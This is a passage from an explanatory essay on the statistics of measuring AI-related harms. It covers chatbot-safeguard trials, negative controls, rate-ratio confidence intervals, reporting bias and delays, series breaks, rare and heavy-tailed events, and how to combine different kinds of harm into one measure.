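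Neither trial could have measured suicides. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a national rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a two-week trial with 625 participants would have to run about 300 times before one death was likely. AI companies have enough users to run a much larger trial. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of accounts and compare suicide rates between the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in suicides, it would need to follow about 22 million people for a year and link their accounts to death records.

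A trial could be much smaller if it included only people at high risk. Suppose a company's software flags users for suicidal planning, and 5% of them would otherwise go to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within a year. About 14,000 flagged users would be enough to detect a reduction of a fifth. They would have to agree to share their hospital records with researchers, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

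Withholding a safeguard from suicidal people would be indefensible if the company knew that the safeguard worked, but often it doesn't know. For example, alerts to parents might save teenagers' lives or might stop teenagers from confiding in anyone. When a company already plans to introduce such a feature over several months, it could choose who gets it first by lottery, and nobody would wait longer than under the original plan.

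### Looking for an effect that can't be real

Without randomisation, researchers can check for hidden bias with a *negative control*, an outcome that the exposure could not have caused. Suppose heavy chatbot users attempt suicide 1.5 times as often as other people but also break their wrists 1.4 times as often. Chatbot use doesn't cause broken wrists, so the two groups must differ in some other way, perhaps in how much they drink or how readily they go to hospital. That difference could also explain most of the apparent effect on suicide attempts.

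Researchers can also use an exposure that should be harmless as a comparison. Yuan and colleagues do something similar by using people who discuss voice assistants as a comparison group, which helps separate the effect of a companion from that of being someone who likes to talk about gadgets.

Good negative controls are hard to find for AI because people consult chatbots about nearly everything. Hospital visits for headaches would be a poor choice, since a chatbot may have advised the patient to go or to stay at home. A broken hip is better because almost everyone with one needs treatment. Even then, finding no link between chatbot use and broken hips only rules out biases that would affect both broken hips and the harm being studied. Despair after a bereavement, for example, could lead to both chatbot use and suicide without making a broken hip more likely.

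### When AI is one link in a chain

In many harms, AI does only part of the work. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average size of the harm

Suppose a hospital's software gives wrong advice in 2% of cases and doctors act on 10% of those errors, which harms 0.2% of patients. A new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but doctors trust it more and act on 30% of its errors, which harms 0.3% of patients. Harm rises by 50% even though the error rate halves. An investigator who asks only whether the software was wrong would miss the doctors' part in the harm.

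When several causes combine, the shares of harm attributable to each can add up to more than 100%. In 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Using assumed probabilities, Srivastava and Sah calculate that quicker human intervention would have reduced the loss by 83% and better testing by 90%. These figures add up to 173% because either measure would have prevented most of the same loss. Similarly, even if AI were responsible for 80% of some type of fraud, better checks at banks might prevent more than 20% of it.

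The formula assumes that harm occurs only when a system fails, which doesn't fit fraud. A voice-cloning program that fools a grandfather is working as intended. AI made the difference only if the fraud would have failed without it. If criminals use cloned voices to cheat 1,000 people, 700 of whom would have believed an ordinary impostor, AI made the difference in 300 cases. Companies could estimate this proportion by making test calls to employees who had agreed to take part, using a cloned voice for a random half and an ordinary impostor for the rest. But this would measure only how persuasive each call was, so it would miss the victims whom criminals reached because AI let them make more calls.

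If every sophisticated cyberattacker uses AI, the attributable fraction becomes (RR − 1) / RR, but there is no comparison group without AI for estimating the relative risk (RR). Comparing today's attacks with those of 2021 would mix the effect of AI with the effects of every other change in computer security since then.

### As AI becomes ordinary

People notice AI less as it becomes part of daily life. Futurism reports that the Danish researchers found only 181 mentions of chatbots in the notes of about 54,000 patients, although far more of them had probably used one. Mentions of harmful use were increasing, partly, the researchers think, because staff had become more aware of chatbots. But doctors rarely write down that a patient used a search engine, and in a few years they may treat chatbots the same way. Recorded cases would then fall even if chatbots did as much harm as ever. Asking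 every patient about chatbots would prevent this, at least where patients recognise the AI they used.

Comparing users with non-users will also get harder. Zhao and colleagues point out that fewer and fewer people have never used AI, so experiments that introduce people to it will become difficult to run. The remaining non-users will be increasingly unusual, and any difference between their health and that of users may reflect their reasons for avoiding AI. Researchers can still ask regular users to stop, or compare different amounts of use or different versions of a product. Comparing versions instead estimates how much harm a safer version would have prevented, which matters most to a company deciding what to release.

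### Subtracting the harm that AI prevents

All these comparisons estimate *net* harm. If a chatbot drives some people to suicide and talks others out of it, the relative risk reflects only the net effect, which can worsen even as the chatbot causes fewer deaths. Suppose chatbots cause 800 deaths and prevent 700 in one year, then cause 500 and prevent 300 the next. The deaths they cause fall by more than a third, but net deaths double from 100 to 200.

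The evidence that chatbots prevent harm is as weak as the evidence that they cause it. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety who used a chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, but the study had no control group. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Some of the researchers worked for the company Slingshot AI. Controlled experiments do suggest that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person.

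Net harm also depends on what people would have done without AI. For driverless cars, the alternative is usually a human driver, whose crash rate researchers can measure. A suicidal person without a chatbot might have called a friend, a crisis line or nobody. The alternatives also change. In 2025, the Trump administration closed the 988 crisis line's dedicated service for LGBTQI+ callers. If some of those callers turned to chatbots, the chatbots' net effect could look better than before because the alternative had got worse.

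A health ministry deciding whether to encourage or restrict chatbots needs the net figure, just as drug regulators weigh a medicine's side effects against the lives it saves. But a bereaved family has good reason to object to subtracting the lives saved from the deaths caused, because saving other people doesn't compensate the family for its loss. Subtraction can also excuse faults that a company could fix. If a chatbot prevents 700 deaths and causes 100 by explaining suicide methods, that fault should be judged by comparing the chatbot with a version that doesn't give the explanations, which might still prevent the 700 deaths and cause none.

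## Testing whether a fall is real

If the harm attributed to AI per unit of exposure is lower than the year before, the products may have become safer. The fall could also be due to chance, to victims reporting less, to reports that haven't arrived yet, or to a change in the counting rules.

### How much of a fall could be chance

Suppose a public database receives 40 reports of poisonings from 10 million conversations with a medicines chatbot in one year, and 60 from 30 million the next. Reports rose by half, but the rate fell from four per million conversations to two. The *rate ratio* is the second rate divided by the first:

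rate ratio = (60 / 30 million) / (40 / 10 million) = 0.50

To find out how far chance could have moved this ratio, statisticians work with its logarithm, because a halving and a doubling are then equally far from no change. With *a* events in the first period and *b* in the second:

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/a + 1/b) = √(1/40 + 1/60) = 0.204

Multiplying 0.204 by 1.96 gives 0.40, and e to the power 0.40 is 1.49. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.49 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.75. The whole interval is below 1, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

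The standard error depends on the number of harmful events, not on the amount of exposure. A comparison based on only five poisonings is imprecise even if they came from a billion conversations. Waymo's injury crashes per mile fell by 18% between its record up to December 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the two periods together cover more than 260 million miles. But with 122 crashes in the first period and 54 in the second, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.60 to 1.13, which includes a rise of up to 13%.

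By the same formula, if exposure is equal in both periods, an analyst needs about 50 events in the first period for an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate. For the same chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, the analyst needs about 350.

All this assumes that events are independent, but some AI harms cluster. One viral case can prompt many imitations, or one faulty update can hurt many people in a week. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of monthly deepfake incidents was 1.85 times what independent events would produce. If the poisonings clustered to the same degree, the analyst would multiply the standard error by the square root of 1.85, and the interval would widen to between 0.29 and 0.86.

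### When the share reported changes

The interval accounts only for chance, not for changes in reporting. In the table below, the chatbot is equally dangerous in both years, but the probability that someone reports a given poisoning halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Poisonings | 100 | 300 |
| Share reported | 40% | 20% |
| Reports | 40 | 60 |
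| Reports per million conversations | 4 | 2 |
| Poisonings per million conversations | 10 | 10 |

The true rate ratio is 1.0, but the analyst sees only the reports, so she still calculates a ratio of 0.50 and an interval of 0.34 to 0.75, which excludes the true value. More data would make her even more confident in a decline that didn't happen. With 4,000 and 6,000 reports, the interval would narrow to between 0.48 and 0.52.

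The error has a simple form:

true ratio = observed ratio / (reporting probability in year 2 / reporting probability in year 1)

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting probabilities can at least calculate how much they would have to change to overturn her result. Here, reporting would have to fall by half to explain the whole decline, but a fall of just over a quarter would make the confidence interval include 1. She can then judge whether a change of that size is plausible.

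She can also set a range for the reporting probability and work out every true ratio that fits. Srivastava and Sah recommend bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, for studies based on incident databases. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. For an observed ratio of 0.50, and leaving chance aside, they are:

| Reporting probability, in both years | Possible true ratio |
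|---|---|
| Between 80% and 100% | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Between 50% and 100% | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| Between 20% and 100% | 0.10 to 2.50 |

Unless the analyst can show that more than half of the second year's poisonings were reported, the chatbot may not have become safer. For most harms, news-based trackers almost certainly miss at least half of the cases. Mengesha and colleagues reasonably use these trackers to set a minimum for the amount of harm, but proving a fall requires a minimum for the first year and a maximum for the second, and a list of known cases can't supply a maximum.

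Knowing the direction of a change in reporting is useful even when its size is unknown. If a company's detection clearly improved, the true ratio must be lower than the observed one, so an observed fall understates the real improvement. If reporting clearly declined, the real improvement is smaller than it looks, or absent. The incident-to-usage ratio discussed earlier supports neither conclusion, because it averages series with opposite biases.

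A change in who uses the product can mislead in a similar way. Srivastava and Sah suggest a measure called the E-value, which shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result entirely. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts it, so 0.50 becomes 2:

E-value = 2 + √(2 × (2 − 1)) = 3.4

For vulnerable users to explain the fall, for example, they would have to be 3.4 times as large a share of all users in the first year as in the second, and also 3.4 times as likely as others to come to harm. A change in reporting affects the count directly, so a twofold change would be enough.

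### Do stable biases cancel?

A bias that stays the same cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this as long as the measurement protocol stays fixed. But a fixed protocol only controls what the analyst does, and the bias in a news-based count depends mostly on what journalists, victims and companies do.

This bias can be unstable, as the case of the robotaxi company Cruise shows. After Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collision reports to California dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. But Abraham and colleagues found that driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the six months after the suspension, because the press was covering the story so heavily. The rise was small enough to be chance, but an analyst relying on the database would have seen no sign that Cruise's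 collisions had almost stopped.

To show that the reporting probability is stable, researchers have to check the source against an independent list of cases more than once. Suppose they take 100 confirmed poisonings from hospital records each year and look for them in the public database, finding 30 the first year and 28 the second. Those counts are close, but with samples this small, the reporting probability could have fallen by as much as 40% or risen by as much as 44%. If the analyst corrects her ratio of 0.50 for the small drop and includes this extra uncertainty, she gets 0.54, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.97. This still indicates a decline, but only barely, because the top of the interval is just below 1.

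Without such a check, she could use the uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues apply to harm and exposure. If she is 95% confident that the reporting probability changed by less than a factor of two in either direction, her interval becomes 0.22 to 1.11, and she can't rule out that nothing improved.

### Reports that have yet to arrive

Reporting delays make harm in recent months look lower than it was, as happens in the AI Incident Database. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023), a paper on tracking epidemics, describes the same downward bias in counts of recent infections.

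Epidemiologists correct for the missing reports by *nowcasting*, or estimating how many events have already happened but will only be reported later. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) explains that the available data form a triangle and nowcasting fills in the rest of the square. In this invented example, it is the end of June, and every report arrives within three months.

| Month of the harm | Reports within 1 month | Within 2 months | Within 3 months |
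|---|---|---|---|
| April | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| May | 36 | 54 | Not yet known |
| June | 33 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The sharp drop in the latest counts, from 54 reports in May to 33 in June, is mostly due to reporting delay. Of April's 50 reports, only 60% had arrived after one month and 90% after two. Dividing each later count by the share that should have arrived gives 54 / 0.9 = 60 for May and 33 / 0.6 = 55 for June, so June's estimated total is higher than April's.

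For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found that reports arrived an average of 170 days after the incident, though a few very late reports raise this average. The curve they fitted implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, 59% within 30 days, and only 82% within six months. If 100 incidents that would eventually be reported happened every month, the count would be 82 for incidents six months old and 59 for those 30 days old, an apparent fall of 28%. Dividing the counts by 0.82 and 0.59 respectively restores both to 100.

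Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months because 95% of observed delays were shorter than that. Their fitted curve suggests that many reports take longer than six months to arrive, so somewhat older months probably need correcting too.

Reporting of deepfakes has been much faster since 2021, with a median delay of one day and an average of 17 days. But the correction for reporting delay can still multiply the latest month's count by up to five. With a multiplier of five, one extra news story adds five incidents to the estimate, so the final point on such a chart is weak evidence.

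Correcting for reporting delays can turn an apparent fall into a rise. Cyberattacks on companies can take years to come to light. A 2014 breach at the hotel group Marriott, for example, became public in 2018. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) studied records of such attacks and found that reported incidents had fallen in the most recent months, but had risen once corrected for the delay.

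The method depends on delays staying the same, but in these data they changed. Among incidents that companies discovered quickly, the average delay grew from less than 60 days in early 2016 to about 140 in early 2018. Sangari and Dallal tested their corrections by predicting what the record would contain a year later. Their predictions from the end of 2017 were too low for recent months, while those from the end of 2018 were mostly too high. The mpox researchers handled changing delays by fitting their model only to recent data, which makes it more current but leaves fewer cases to fit it to.

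A simpler safeguard is to compare yearly counts taken equally long after each year ends. For example, an analyst can compare the number of 2026 incidents on record at the end of January 2027 with the number of 2025 incidents on record at the end of January 2026. This requires saved copies of the database and stable reporting delays, but no statistical model. Neither approach counts harms that nobody reports.

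### Joining a series across a break

Series breaks affect nearly every source of data on AI harm.

| What changed | Example | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting threshold | The 2025 change to US crash reporting | Count only cases that both rules cover, such as crashes with an injury |
| The reporting form | The field for AI-generated files on the child-abuse hotline's form | Reclassify a sample of older reports |
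| The detection software | A company's new abuse classifier | Run both versions on the same conversations |
| The sample | New hospitals in the US injury system | Run both samples for a year |
| A one-off event | OpenAI's bulk removal of shared links | Publish the trend with and without it |

The best way to correct for a change in counting rules is to apply both the old and new rules for a while. Suppose a regulator counted 2,000 incidents last year under its old rule and 1,080 this year under a narrower one, an apparent fall of 46%. If 120 of 200 incidents counted under the old rule during the overlap also meet the new one, last year's total is equivalent to about 2,000 × 0.6 = 1,200 incidents under the new rule, and the fall is about 10%.

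The overlap gives only an estimate of the share of cases that meet the new rule. With 200 cases, the true share could be from 53% to 67%, so the change could be from a fall of 19% to a rise of 2%, even before allowing for chance in the yearly totals. A longer overlap would narrow this range. The analyst should also calculate a separate share for each level of severity, because a new threshold usually removes minor cases and leaves the serious ones.

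If nobody ran the old and new rules in parallel, analysts can sometimes apply the new rule to old records, provided the records are detailed enough. Otherwise, starting a new series is safer than guessing the size of the jump.

Some breaks in a series are never announced, and software can search for them by looking for abrupt shifts. But it can't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the record, and the result depends on how sensitive the software is set to be. Abraham and colleagues ran their deepfake series through 20 settings, and whether risk appeared to fall in 2025 depended partly on the setting. Ten settings divided the series into three periods, with risk still elevated when the data ended in September 2025. Four produced five periods, as in the more detailed analysis described earlier, with risk falling almost to its average in 2025.

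### Harms too rare for a trend

The formula for the rate ratio fails when one of the counts is zero, as often happens with deaths. The analyst can use the *rule of three* instead. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no events in *n* units of exposure is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* units with no events, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

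American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that it causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without killing anyone. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which would not quite have been enough even if they had caused no deaths.

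Showing that deaths are *declining* takes far more driving. If a fleet has one death per 200 million miles and then halves that rate, an analyst would need about 50 deaths in the first period to detect the improvement reliably. That means about 10 billion miles in each period. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would take more than 50 years to drive enough miles for one period.

With counts this small, a simpler test is to calculate how often chance alone would produce the same pattern. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death in its first 171 million miles, and none on record in the next 92 million. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, all three crashes would have happened in the first period 27% of the time. Even a drop from five deaths to none over equal distances would not meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

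### Quiet years and heavy tails

A fall is even harder to confirm for some kinds of harm, because a few enormous events cause most of the damage. Statisticians call such losses *heavy-tailed*. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the idea with people's heights. If heights followed this kind of distribution, with the same average as today, some 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that there were no longer any giants.

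Researchers have argued for years about whether war has really declined. No conflict since the Second World War has killed nearly as many people, and writers such as the psychologist Steven Pinker see this "long peace" as part of a real decline in violence. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Those that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Six decades without such a war are therefore not enough to show that the danger has fallen.

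Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted a war as large if it had more than about 26,600 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars in the 117 years to 1939 and five in the next 64. The later rate is 0.48 times the earlier one, but the formula gives an interval of 0.18 to 1.29, which includes 1, meaning no change. Clauset then simulated many histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as quiet as the one after 1939. The present pattern would have to last about another 100 years to count as good evidence of a change.

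Neither analysis proves that war is as likely as ever. A test that needs another century of data to detect a decline would not yet detect one that began in 1945, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that the data neither support nor rule out a structural change.

They also estimate that the true average death toll of major conflicts is about twice the average in the historical record, because any record probably leaves out the worst events that could happen. An average of AI losses so far could be too low for the same reason.

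The dispute is also about which measure of exposure to divide by. Pinker divides war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen, and that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Similarly, if the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on a few powerful models or a shared supplier, dividing by the number of chatbot messages could make the rate fall every year without anyone becoming safer.

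Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are becoming heavy-tailed. More than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could hurt thousands of companies at once. In the hypothetical example below, ordinary incidents halve while the risk of a catastrophe doubles.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a $10 billion catastrophe | 1% | 2% |
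| Expected loss from catastrophe | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total expected loss | $110 million | $205 million |

The danger has nearly doubled, but there is a 97% chance that neither year has a catastrophe, in which case recorded losses fall by half.

For harms like these, evidence has to come from near misses, safety tests and models of how a disaster might unfold. Such estimates can be useful even with little data, but they can also be badly wrong. Trout and colleagues describe how nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years.

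### Adding up deaths, money and rights

A claim that overall AI harm is declining requires a way to combine different harms. Srivastava and Sah note that financial losses, days of patient harm and hours of downtime need a common scale before anyone can compare them across industries.

Health researchers measure the harm from illness and injury in *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. A death that cuts a life short by 50 years counts as 50 DALYs. If a year of depression has a weight of 0.3, 100 people who are depressed for a year lose 30 DALYs. This works reasonably well for crashes, poisonings and self-harm, although some people object that an old person's death counts for less than a young person's. DALYs leave out stolen savings, except where the loss makes someone ill, and they don't readily account for the harm to a healthy person who spends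 a night in jail because of a false face match.

A broader option is to weight each incident by severity. Abraham and colleagues did this for 75 driverless-car incidents, using weights of 1, 3, 10 or 50. The number of incidents stayed flat, but the weighted total rose, with a p-value of 0.078, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

This result depends heavily on how the incidents were rated. The ratings came from a field for national security impact, and no incident received the top score, not even the deaths in the 2016 Tesla crash and the 2018 Uber crash. Allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software scored higher than either death. Rating the two deaths as severe would add nearly 100 points, all in the first half of the record, to a total of 180. That could easily turn the rise into a fall.

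Even with perfect ratings, the trend can rise or fall depending on the weights. In this invented example, deaths decrease while fraud and wrongful arrests increase. Both weightings give one point to each million dollars lost and to each wrongful arrest, but they give different numbers of points to each death.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Money lost to fraud | $100 million | $180 million | +80% |
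| Wrongful arrests | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total with 10 points per death | 220 | 270 | +23% |
| Total with 50 points per death | 620 | 510 | −18% |

The total falls only if a death counts for more than 22.5 points. The right weight is a moral judgement that data on harm cannot establish, so an analyst who publishes an index should also publish this break-even weight. Readers who disagree with her values can then see whether they would reach a different conclusion.

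The alternative to a single index is a dashboard that shows each harm as a separate series with its own exposure and margin of error. If every series falls, the total falls under any set of positive weights, so nobody has to agree on the value of a life. If some rise and others fall, readers can see the trade-off instead of relying on an index's weights. This matters because the harms can fall on different people, and a drop in fraud doesn't help someone jailed after a false match.

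However, a dashboard makes it easier to find a decline that isn't there. With 20 independent series and no real changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change significantly. A company could then advertise whichever series appeared to improve. Publishers can reduce this problem by fixing the list of series in advance and applying a stricter test to each one. Abraham and colleagues corrected for the number of tests when they examined 17 events that might have affected driverless-car incidents, such as new regulations and fatal crashes. None of the 17 had a significant effect after the correction.
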